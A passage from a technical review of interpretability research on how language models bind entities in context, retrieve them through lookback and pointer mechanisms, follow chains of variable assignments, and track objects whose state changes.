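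People now often edit models without first locating what they want to change. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to moral judgements, skipped causal tracing and used ROME at a software toolkit's default layer. This is reasonable if Hase and colleagues are right that the choice of layer matters far more than where tracing finds the fact. Even recent editing results often come from old models. *CounterMoral* ran its main experiments on GPT-2 XL and a smaller one on Llama-2-7b.

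Researchers can locate an inserted fact afterwards. ROME's rank-one change shifts every row of the edited matrix along the same direction, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this pattern can help identify the edited layer. Nobody has found a comparable pattern for facts learned in ordinary training.

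## How language models bind items in a text and retrieve them

ROME links the Space Needle to Paris by changing a model's weights, but a prompt can link two items while the weights stay the same. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) looked for such links in the activations. In their prompts, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city Bob lives in. They ran most of their experiments on LLaMA-30b.

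### A binding ID for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair an abstract label, the binding ID, and adds a vector for it at both positions. If pair $k$ consists of the name $e_k$ and the country $a_k$, the vectors at the two positions are roughly

$$z_{e_k}=f_E(e_k)+b_E(k),\qquad z_{a_k}=f_A(a_k)+b_A(k).$$

The $f$ terms represent the name and the country. The $b$ terms represent the binding ID and don't depend on which name or country they accompany. Alice and France both get ID 0, while Bob and Thailand get ID 1. The vectors $b_E(1)$ and $b_A(1)$ needn't be identical, as long as the model matches them. To answer the question, the model looks up the country whose ID matches Bob's.

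If this is right, the vector at "France" affects the answer only through the country and the ID. Replacing it with the vector for the first country in another prompt should link Alice to the new country, because the ID is still 0. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorisability. To test it, they replaced the activations at that position in every layer with those from the other prompt, and kept the vectors at the other positions in the story fixed so that the change couldn't affect them. The model linked Alice to the new country and still gave the right answer for Bob. When they replaced the name as well, the model linked the new name to the new country, and when asked about Alice, it gave the candidate answers roughly equal probabilities.

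The hypothesis also predicts position independence: moving a vector shouldn't change what it is bound to. LLaMA builds position into the matching step of attention, so one can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector. Exchanging the positions of Alice and Bob hardly affected the answers. Exchanging the countries' positions had a small, gradual effect that favoured whichever country came later, regardless of the person in the question. Feng and Steinhardt attribute this effect to the position encoding, which tends to reduce attention to distant tokens. Neither exchange switched the answers, as it would have if position were the link.

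### Swapping two binding IDs

A more direct test changes the IDs and leaves the names and countries in place. Feng and Steinhardt took the vector at the second country, subtracted the vector at the first, and averaged the difference over 500 samples. Because the countries vary, their content averages out, leaving an estimate of

$$\Delta_A=b_A(1)-b_A(0).$$

Adding $\Delta_A$ at "France" changes its ID from 0 to 1, and subtracting it at "Thailand" changes that ID from 1 to 0. A similar difference vector swaps the IDs of the two names.

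| | No change | Country IDs swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Thailand | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted answer for Alice | Paris | Bangkok | Paris |
| Predicted answer for Bob | Bangkok | Paris | Bangkok |

The model behaved as predicted. Its accuracy, measured against the original text and corrected for the preference for later countries, was at least 99 per cent without any change. Swapping the country IDs reduced it to 3 per cent or less, and swapping the name IDs reduced it to 1 per cent or less. Swapping both brought it back to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the effect depends on the vectors' directions.

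The changed links also affect further reasoning. One task included the facts that the person living in Paris likes tan and the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and asked which colour someone in the story likes. LLaMA-65b answered 73 to 79 per cent of these questions correctly. Swapping either set of IDs alone lowered accuracy to 24 to 28 per cent, and swapping both restored it to 71 to 77 per cent.

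Averaging is meant to remove the names from the estimated vectors, but some trace of them could remain. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) guards against this by estimating the ID vectors from half of the entities and then applying the swap, at the position of the question, to entities from the other half.

### How general binding IDs are

Although binding IDs are numbered 0 and 1, they are not strictly discrete. In LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between the two IDs, then added new vectors made by mixing known ID vectors in various proportions. Many of these mixtures worked as IDs even though the model had not produced them. But when the vectors for the two pairs were close together, accuracy dropped to about 50 per cent, which is chance. This suggests that the model reserves a subspace for IDs, where it can tell distant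 points apart but confuses nearby ones.

Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the swaps worked more reliably in larger models. The vectors also transfer between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the original IDs in a name-and-country task with three pairs, then added difference vectors from different sources. Vectors from the same task gave 88 per cent accuracy, and vectors from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent. Random vectors gave 31 per cent, close to the chance level of 33 per cent.

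Feng and Steinhardt also found that Tulu-13b, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, didn't use binding IDs in a multiple-choice task. The prompt listed options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before showing a film review, and the model had to answer with a letter. Feng and Steinhardt copied activations from a prompt in which the letters were swapped, but only at the end of the option word and the whitespace after it. The order and wording of the options were the same in both prompts, so copying a binding ID shouldn't have changed the answers. But copying these activations almost completely switched the letters the model gave. The activations for each option evidently contained its letter directly, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

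### What the ID encodes

The numbers 0 and 1 in these experiments follow the order of the pairs in the text. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, tested whether the model represents that order. Their prompts listed seven objects and the box that held each one, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and ended with a query such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the box's letter in the query and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the vectors were arranged along one direction by the box's place in the list, which Dai and colleagues call the ordering ID.

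Moving the vector for Box Z along that direction in equal steps moved the answer down the list. In one example, the answer started as coffee, and six steps should have changed it to stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat in turn. The model gave the expected answer at every step except the third, where it answered map again instead of coat. This happened because each ordering ID covers a range of values, so a fixed step can land in the same range twice or skip one. The same kind of subspace appeared in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

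This is compatible with position independence because order in a list is not the same as position in the text. When Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, every token moved, but the value along the ordering direction hardly depended on the filler's length. Feng and Steinhardt also changed positions only after the model had computed the vectors, so an ID can record that France came first and still work when the vector is moved.

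An ordering ID doesn't by itself represent a relation. Dai and colleagues rewrote the lists to mention the same objects and boxes without saying that any object was in a box, and the vectors still encoded the order almost as clearly. The model seems to number the items even when the text doesn't relate them, and can then treat items with matching numbers as a pair.

One number per item isn't enough when a text gives several facts about each person. The same three researchers took this up in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, where Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) propose that models use two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation. Take the text "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm. Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin." If it contains only these two people, the cities form a grid:

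| | Relation 1 (origin) | Relation 2 (residence) |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1 (Sean) | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2 (Jose) | Austin | Berlin |

The prompt then ends with "like Sean to Perm, Jose to", which the model has to complete. On this account, the model takes relation 2 from Perm and entity 2 from Jose, and retrieves the city in that cell. In layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a regression predicted both numbers almost perfectly from two to five directions in the vectors at the cities. Shifting a vector by one step along the relation direction made the original answer less likely and the answer from the next cell more likely. Disturbing these directions lowered accuracy, while disturbing random ones had little or no effect. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

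Two results suggest that the model's IDs depend partly on content. When a text said that Bob hates being a guard and dislikes being a student, the two jobs were close together on the relation axis, although they came from separate relations. The subspace also shifts between subjects, so directions learned from one kind of text had to be corrected before they worked well on another. The texts were synthetic, and Dai and colleagues didn't study how the model computes the IDs.

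Researchers who know where a model represents bindings can read them without asking the model a question. Dai and colleagues describe how Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used a binding subspace to extract explicit propositions from activations, with what they call propositional probes. In one test text, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada, and the person living in Canada is then said to be female. A correct reading links "female" to the CEO, against the stereotype. On this test, Dai and colleagues' grid method identified the right person in 95 per cent of texts that matched the stereotype and 94 per cent of those that contradicted it. They report that this is better than the earlier method.

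### From binding to answer

An ID helps only if the model can use it to retrieve the right item when it reaches the question. Davies and colleagues (2023) searched for the components that do this by learning a mask, a set of on-off switches that determine which parts of the activations to patch. Their method looks for a small set of parts that, when patched, changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. A 2024 paper led by Nikhil Prakash described a circuit for lists of objects in boxes, in which a pair's position in the list guides retrieval. With seven pairs, however, position alone poorly predicted what the model did.

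Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, give a more detailed account of retrieval, built around what they call a lookback:

1. The model copies a piece of reference information, such as an ordering ID, to two places. One copy, the address, goes to the position that holds the information the model may need later.
2. That information, the payload, sits next to the address in the same residual stream.
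3. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later position, such as the end of the question.
4. An attention head at the later position forms its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. The two copies match, so the head attends to the right position and copies the payload.

The copies needn't be identical, as long as they produce a high match score. Using the pointer to fetch the payload is dereferencing, in the sense used in the first section.

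Unlike an induction head, which matches a repeated token, a lookback can match ordering IDs that appear nowhere in the text. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training might favour this design because a model processes the story before the question appears, so working out every possible answer in advance would be wasteful. The model can instead store addresses next to payloads and use them when a question comes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a compatible result for boxes whose contents change. Probes of Llama-3.1-70B indicated that the last position's residual stream doesn't contain a summary of what is in every box.

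### A lookback in two stages

Prakash and colleagues tested their account on stories about what people believe. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers analysed 80 cases that Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered correctly.

In their account, the model needs two lookbacks to get from Carla and the cup to "coffee". At the position of "coffee", it stores the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup as addresses and the drink's ordering ID as the payload. At the end of the question, pointers to Carla and the cup retrieve that payload, which amounts to "the second drink". The model then uses this payload as a pointer in the second lookback, which retrieves the word "coffee".

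An interchange intervention can distinguish the second pointer from the answer. In the counterfactual story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the correct answer is "tea" and the correct pointer is "the first drink". Prakash and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position from the run on this story into the run on the original one. When they copied it at a layer between 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to both questions but is the first drink in the original story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. The last position therefore holds the pointer between layers 34 and 52 and the answer after layer 56.

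They also found the addresses. Swapping the vectors at the two drinks in layers 33 to 38 redirected the model to the other drink, as expected if those vectors contain the addresses and payloads. When the story states that Bob can see Carla, the model performs another lookback. It forms an ID for the relation between observer and observed, then uses it to retrieve information about Carla when answering questions about Bob's beliefs.

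### Three kinds of pointer

All these lookback stories have two characters, and with two items "the second drink" picks out the answer reliably. Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked whether models still rely on order when the list gets longer. They distinguish three kinds of pointer that could be at the end of a question such as "What does Tim love?":

- A positional pointer contains the place of the group in the list, such as "the fourth clause".
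- A lexical pointer contains the item from the question, "Tim", and retrieves whatever is bound to Tim.
- A reflexive pointer refers directly to the answer, "tea", and retrieves it from wherever it occurs in the text.

Normally all three lead to the same answer, so one has to find a pair of prompts for which they don't:

- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
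- Counterfactual: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

The researchers copy the residual stream at the last position from the counterfactual run into the original run, just before the model retrieves the answer. What the model answers then depends on which pointer it uses:

| Pointer used | Content from the counterfactual | Answer in the original text |
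|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | Pie | Pie |
| None, because the patch has no effect | | Tea |

"Pie" is ambiguous because it is also the correct answer to the counterfactual question, so the copied vector might already contain the answer instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" in the counterfactual with "cod", which doesn't occur in the original. The model should say "cod" if the vector contains the answer, but a pointer would have nothing to find in the original text. At the layer just before retrieval, the model didn't answer "cod". One layer later it did, so it can name a food that is missing from the text. The vector therefore held a pointer before retrieval and the answer afterwards.

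### Why some answers need a reflexive pointer

A lexical pointer doesn't work for the question "Who loves tea?" when the text is "Tim loves tea". The pointer contains "tea" and has to match a position where "tea" is stored together with the answer, "Tim". But "Tim" comes before "tea", so the model can't store anything about tea at that position.

A reflexive pointer avoids this problem. At the first "tea", the model copies in a pointer to Tim, which is possible because Tim comes earlier. The model then copies this pointer to the "tea" in the question, and from there to the last position. Finally, an attention head uses the pointer to find "Tim" and copy the name.

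This route requires an additional retrieval, so the model should use the reflexive information earlier in the network. Gur-Arieh and colleagues exchanged vectors in the list itself and found that a two-billion-parameter Gemma model uses reflexive information there in layers 6 to 12, compared with layers 12 to 19 for positional and lexical information. They also blocked attention from the item in the question to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. When the answer came first in its group, blocking this attention in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6 per cent. When the answer came later, so that a lexical pointer could work, accuracy stayed at 90 per cent even if the item in the question couldn't attend to any of the items in the list. The model can build a lexical pointer from the item in the question alone.

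The direction of attention rules out the lexical route here, but not the positional one. The model could find that tea is in the fourth clause and then look for the name there. This would be enough with two or three groups. The model needs the reflexive pointer when it can no longer distinguish the fourth clause from the third or fifth.

### What happens with twenty groups

Most of the tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues used 20 groups, usually of three items each, such as a musician, a style and an instrument. They studied nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two of the ten tasks, and two smaller models, Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-7b-it, on all ten.

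The positional pointer largely determined the answer when it referred to the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of Gemma-2-2b-it's answers. Many of the others matched none of the three predictions but came from groups close to the one the positional pointer referred to, which suggests that the pointer gave only an approximate position. Lexical and reflexive pointers, by contrast, each favoured a single group. The model relied mainly on the reflexive pointer when the answer was the first item in its group, mainly on the lexical one when it was the last, and on both when it was in the middle. This pattern held across the nine models, although the positional pointer was more effective in larger Qwen models.

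To test whether these three pointers are enough to explain the model's choices, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\!\left(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive pointers refer to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The first term adds a bell curve centred on group $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on the place in the list. The last two terms each add a fixed amount to one group.

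The curve's width determines how well the model can tell neighbouring groups apart. With a width of 1, the group next to the correct one gets about 61 per cent of the correct one's positional support. With a width of 4, it gets about 97 per cent, so position barely distinguishes the two. When the researchers fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2b-it, the curve was narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

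They obtained the data by averaging 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and fitted the formula to 70 per cent of them. They then compared its predictions with the model's probabilities for the items in the list, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical distributions. These are the results for Gemma-2-2b-it on the music task, depending on where the answer stood in its group:

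| Pointers in the formula | Answer first | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Only positional, always exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula scores about 0.95 for agreement with the model on this measure, which doesn't mean it predicts 95 per cent of the model's answers. An exact positional pointer alone does worse than assigning every group the same probability, because it puts all its probability on one group and the model often chooses another. Keeping all three pointers but making the positional one exact gives about 0.85, so the blur also improves the fit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula only to Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-7b-it, with similar results.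 The formula leaves out some interactions. For instance, the lexical pointer had more influence when it pointed to a group near the positional pointer's group, and less when it pointed to one near the reflexive pointer's group.

The earlier results for two pairs still stand. Feng and Steinhardt replaced France with a country from another prompt, which contained different names. A lexical pointer to Alice would have had no match at the new country, yet the model still linked Alice to it. An ID based on order was evidently enough for two pairs. The evidence from longer lists counts against the idea that models bind items *only* by such an ID, since lexical and reflexive pointers depend on the items themselves.

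### Errors in long lists

The interventions deliberately set the pointers against each other, but in ordinary use the pointers agree, so the 20 per cent figure doesn't mean that models fail on most questions about the middle of a list. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional pointer agree with whichever of the reflexive or lexical pointers the question mainly relied on, Gemma-2-2b-it consistently gave the answer they pointed to. Mistakes become more likely when the exact pointers weaken and the model has to fall back on position, and it should then tend to choose a neighbouring group over a distant one. The researchers saw this when they removed the item that a lexical or reflexive pointer referred to, which left the model with a blurred range of positions around the right one.

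How well the positional pointer works depends more on the number of groups than on the length of the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with sentences such as "this is a known fact" until they were as long as the list of 20, and the pointer still worked better in the lists with fewer groups. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the model confuses IDs that are close together in a subspace, since more groups have to share the same subspace. In probes of the activations, the first and last groups were easy to tell apart, while those in the middle overlapped more as the list grew.

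Text length also has a separate effect. When the researchers put filler between the 20 groups, the balance of pointers changed little at first, even when the text became ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical pointer lost influence and the positional one became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information from the middle of a long text less reliably than from its start or end. They tested lists with filler sentences, so this is still a hypothesis for ordinary documents.

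Their lists also never repeated an item. If Ann loves ale in one clause and pie in a later one, a lexical pointer to Ann matches both clauses, so the model needs something else to determine which one is current.

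## How chains of variables are followed and changed values are handled

Answering "Who loves pie?" requires following one binding, while the three-line program in the first section requires following two, from *j* to *k* and from *k* to 2. Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer on programs of this kind and traced how the number gets from the line that contains it to the answer.

### A model that has seen only assignments

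The programs have 17 lines. Each of the first 16 sets a variable, written as a lowercase letter, to a digit or to another variable. The last line names a variable, and the model has to give its digit. Here is a shortened example:

```
b = 8
c = 3
q = b
d = c
z = q
#z:
```

Finding the answer takes three steps, from *z* to *q*, from *q* to *b* and from *b* to 8. The lines that set *c* and *d* are distractors. In the full programs, distractors can also branch off the relevant chain. The queried chains have one to four steps, and each length is equally common.

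In early experiments with shorter chains or fewer distractors, models could take shortcuts, such as answering with the digit from the longest chain. The final generator therefore builds several long chains into each program. It extends existing chains with a probability proportional to the cube of their length, so a three-line chain is 27 times as likely to grow as a one-line chain.

The model has 12 layers with 8 heads each, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and 37.8 million parameters. It was trained only on 450,000 programs. Its final accuracy on programs held back from training was over 99.9 per cent.

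The model learned the task in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, accuracy stayed at about 12 per cent, little better than guessing among ten digits, because the model had learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent. At this stage the model mostly gave the digit in the first line, or sometimes the second. It was right over 90 per cent of the time when the answer was in line 1, and about 65 per cent when it was in line 2. This works better than one might expect because the generator tends to put the digits of long chains near the top. Another transition began around step 14,000, and accuracy eventually passed 99 per cent wherever the answer was. Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases at similar points.

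### Following the 8 to the colon

To trace the number, Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions, patching in activations from a program in which the 8 was a different digit. If the model then gave the new digit, the patched activations carried the number. For the lines `b = 8`, `q = b`, `z = q` and `#z:`, their results fit this route:

1. The number stays at "8" until layer 6. Head 6.5 (head 5 in layer 6), with some help from head 7.7, then copies it to the "b" in `q = b`.
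2. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 carry it on to the "q" in `z = q`, and from there to the "z" in the query.
3. Heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 copy it to the colon, where the model predicts the answer.

Head 8.3 takes part in both middle moves. This suggests that the model represents the binding similarly on each line, so one head can handle different steps of a chain.

The model passes the number down the program from line to line, rather than searching upwards from the query as a person might. It can't restrict this work to the chain that matters, because information only flows forward and the query comes last. When the model processes `q = b`, the query hasn't appeared yet and could be about *z* or *d*, so the model has to treat a distractor chain of the same form in the same way.

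Wu and colleagues trained linear probes at the end of each line to read off the current value of every variable. Even in the best layer, the probes got only 30.87 per cent of the assigned variables right and recovered the complete program state in 8.90 per cent of cases. The paper concludes that the model tracks only the relevant bindings. That can't be quite right for positions before the query, where the model has no information about which variable will be queried. More probably, each value stays at the line that set it, and no single position collects them all.

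### Numbers and names in separate subspaces

The "b" in `q = b` can find the 8 only if the vector at "8" also encodes that this line sets *b*. Wu and colleagues looked for both the digit and the variable name in the vectors that enter layer 6 at the right-hand side of each line. They reduced the 512 dimensions to 256 principal components and trained two classifiers, each restricted to a small subset of them. One used 10 components to predict the digit, and the other used 26 to predict the name of the variable on the left.

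Swapping only the number components between programs had the intended effect on the answer in 92.17 per cent of cases, and swapping only the name components did so in 87.08 per cent. The model therefore uses both subspaces, and one can largely change a number without changing the name attached to it.

Together with the results for the heads, this suggests that each step works as follows. The vector at "8" contains the name *b* and the number 8. At the "b" in `q = b`, a head forms a query from *b*, matches it against the name in that vector and copies the number. The vector at this "b" now contains the name *q* and the number 8, so the same operation can work on the next line. Wu and colleagues call this addressable memory, and the variable's name serves as the address.

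### Where the trace runs out

The shortcut from the second phase remains in the finished model. When the answer is in line 1 and the chain has more than one step, the first layer moves the number almost directly to the colon without following the chain. The general mechanism overrides the shortcut only when the shortcut would give a wrong answer. This hardly matters on the training distribution, but Wu and colleagues also tested programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was in line 2 or later. When it was in line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, even though the general mechanism should have been able to solve them.

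A bigger gap in the explanation is that the route above covers only the shorter chains, while a quarter of the programs have four steps. In those programs, the traced number disappears after the second line of the chain, yet the model answers correctly. The intervention changes one digit and copies one position at a time, so it can miss a number that takes several routes at once. It also can't detect a stage in which the model works out which variable leads to which before it fetches any number.

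The model had trained on chains of at most four steps, but in tests its accuracy remained high on chains of up to 13, provided the answer wasn't in the first lines. This is good evidence that it didn't memorise a separate procedure for each chain length. It is also puzzling, because carrying a number through 13 lines, to the query and then to the colon takes 14 moves. Each move needs a later layer than the one before, and the model has only 12 layers.

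Part of this success may be easier to achieve than it looks. If these programs had the usual 16 assignments, a chain of 13 leaves only three other lines, so there are at most three wrong digits to choose from. One of them has to be in line 1, because that line has no earlier variable to refer to. A model that has learned to reject that digit has at most two others to avoid.

Wu and colleagues kept 10 per cent of the combinations of a variable and a number out of training, so the model might never have seen `k = 7`, for example. It did about as well on these combinations as on the rest, but every letter and digit had appeared in training in other combinations. The paper reports no test with an unfamiliar variable name. Such a test would be hard to interpret in this design, because the model would have had no chance to learn a useful embedding for the new letter.

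### One step per layer, or doubling

A transformer can follow a chain in far fewer layers than the chain has steps. Take `a = 5`, `b = a`, `c = b` and so on up to `h = g`. Going from *h* to 5 takes eight steps. Suppose that in each round, every line looks up the variable it currently refers to and takes over whatever that variable's line has found so far. This is what happens to the line for *h*:

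| Round | What the line for *h* contains | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| Start | *h* is *g* | 1 |
| 1 | *h* is *f* | 2 |
| 2 | *h* is *d* | 4 |
| 3 | *h* is 5 | 8 |

The last round works because, by then, the line for *d* already holds the value 5. All lines update at the same time, which suits a transformer because it processes all positions in parallel.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, turned this idea into a theorem about a task called *k*-hop induction. The model repeats an induction head's lookup *k* times, each time from the position it has just reached. In "baebcabebdea", the first hop goes from the final "a" to the previous "a" and lands on the "b" after it. The second hop goes from that "b" to the previous "b" and returns the "c" after it.

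A transformer with one head per layer can solve the task with

$$L=\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 16 hops that is six layers, and for 13 it is five. Sanford and colleagues also show that the depth has to grow with the logarithm of *k* unless the model is very wide. This second result rests on an unproven but widely used conjecture about distributed computing, which concerns how many rounds of communication it takes to tell one large ring of nodes from two rings of half the size.

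Models with two to six layers were also trained on sequences of 100 tokens, with up to 16 hops. Six layers were enough for 16 hops, five for 8 and four for 4, as the formula predicts. Their attention patterns also resembled the intermediate results of the construction, so the models seem to have learned something like doubling without being instructed to.

The assignment model might also use doubling, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this. To do so, they would have had to change the variable names along the chain as well as the digit at its end. For short chains, the number moves roughly one step per layer, and with 12 layers and at most four steps in training, there was little need for a faster method. Doubling could explain how the model handles 13 steps. It could perhaps also explain why the number disappears in chains of four, because it would jump over some of the lines.

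### When a variable gets a new value

The programs that Wu and colleagues print set each variable only once. A Python programmer can also write this:

```
x = 1
x = 2
print(x)
```

If a program sets *x* to 1 and later to 2, a computer replaces the 1 with the 2. A transformer can't alter earlier positions, so both records remain and both match a query for *x*. If a head scores them equally, it reads half of each. The model therefore has to select the right record or work out the current value when it reads.

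An attention head could pick a variable's latest value by giving later records higher scores, but this conflicts with matching by name. Suppose the score rises by 4 points per line. Of two records for *x* on neighbouring lines, the newer one then gets a weight of 0.98. But an unrelated variable set in line 16 also gets 60 points more than *x* set in line 1, so a matching name would have to add 64 points to keep *x* ahead by 4. A single match score therefore can't easily represent both "same name" and "most recent", though real heads may solve the problem in other ways, for instance by marking a record as outdated when they read the next one for the same variable.

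Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, proposes a kind of attention with the missing rule built in. Queries and keys consist only of the numbers 1 and −1, and each query reads one value:

$$o_i=v_\ell,\qquad \ell=\max\{\,j<i : k_j=q_i\,\}.$$

The head at position $i$ returns the value from the latest earlier position whose key matches exactly, or zero if there is none. While generating text, such a model can store its keys and values in an ordinary dictionary, where a new value overwrites the old one with the same key. After the two lines above, the entry for *x* would contain only 2.

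So far, this exactness has come with weaker performance. Brösamle trained language models of this type with up to 834 million parameters, and the larger ones predicted text about as well as ordinary transformers roughly half their size. They were also clearly worse at recalling rare phrases and at finding a single fact in a long text. Brösamle describes the training method as a first attempt and reports shortcomings in it, so the gap may be due more to training than to the rule itself.

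Ordinary language models have trouble with outdated values. *Unable to Forget* (2025) gave models a stream of updates such as "The current value of tools is hammer", with up to 46 items and 400 different values, and asked for the latest value of each item. An item's name is easy to find in such a stream, but every earlier update for that item matches it just as well. The paper identifies this interference, rather than the search, as the limiting factor.

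### Boxes whose contents change

Kim and Schuster introduced the best-known test of this ability in 2023. As *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes it, a text lists the contents of seven boxes, then gives 1 to 12 operations that change them. The model has to identify what each box contains after these operations. Boxes that no operation affects need separate scores, because the model can copy their contents from the opening list.

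According to *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024), Kim and Schuster tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 without fine-tuning, and only models with additional training on code reliably tracked what was in each box. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) similarly found that fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic made it considerably better at naming the contents of a box in a simpler version of the task with no operations.

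*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found tracking in models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the idea that it takes a large model trained on code is now out of date. It used natural stories instead of lists of operations, which it compares to puzzles or programs. Large enough models were more accurate than people, and both people and models did worse as the situation became more complex.

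A model can reach high accuracy either by updating its records after each change or by working everything out at the end. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examined this mainly in CodeLlama-13B, an open model for programming. At the last token before the answer, probes predicted whether an object was in the box the question asked about with nearly 0.9 accuracy, where chance is about 0.5. Probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 0.3. If the model applied the operations to the queried box one by one in successive layers, probes should find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers, but they didn't. The model seems to gather all the relevant statements at once when it reaches the question.

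Adding an object to a box works much like the bindings in the previous section, but removing one works quite differently. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the vector at "jar" contains a tag that makes the model less likely to output "jar" later, whichever box the question is about. When the researchers erased this tag, the model listed the jar again. Erasing the corresponding signal at the box's label made no difference. In the original test, each object is in only one box, so a model can answer correctly without tracking which box the object was removed from.

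The researchers therefore wrote prompts for which this rule gives the wrong answer. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the model wrongly left the object out:

| Operation and question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84 | 49 |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56 | 27 |
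| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62 | 1 |

The prompt about the hat is a slightly unfair test, since a person might also assume the wrong box number was a mistake and remove the hat anyway. The prompt about the pills doesn't have this problem. Erasing the tag in a single layer fixed 59 to 74 per cent of the failures with hats and pills. For the peach, it fixed only 24 per cent of the smaller model's failures, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two operations right.

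*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studied how four Gemma and Llama models handle swaps. For example, the text says that Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, then says to swap the items. The model is then asked what Box R contains. It could store the new arrangement when it reads the swap sentence, or it could keep the old bindings and redirect the question when it comes.

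The patching results support redirection. Information about the sock went from its first mention to the answer without passing through the box labels in the swap sentence, but information about the boxes did pass through that sentence. The model evidently uses the swap to turn a question about Box R into a lookup of what Box S originally contained, which is a chain of two steps, like the one from *j* to *k* to 2.

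In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to choose the right object with 0.89 accuracy, compared with 1.00 for the whole model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. Oh and Demberg call one group of these heads dereferencers. When they copied the group's attention pattern from a prompt whose answer was the first object on the list, the logit of the original prompt's first object, the rabbit, rose by 6.79. In a control where the two prompts differed only in their objects, the other prompt's object gained only 0.26, so the heads determine which position the model reads from rather than which object is there. The details vary between models, and in the Llama models the binding information was mainly in the keys. The main test had one swap, and a harder version added a second as a distractor.

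### A hundred changes in a row

Redirecting a question gets harder when many changes affect the same objects, because the order of the changes matters. Swapping the first two items of A B C and then the last two gives B C A, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C A B.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models on sequences of 100 such rearrangements of three or five objects. Most of the models started out as Pythia-160M, and they had to give the new order after every change. Applying the changes one at a time, with one layer for each, would take 100 layers. But one can also combine neighbouring changes before applying them to anything:

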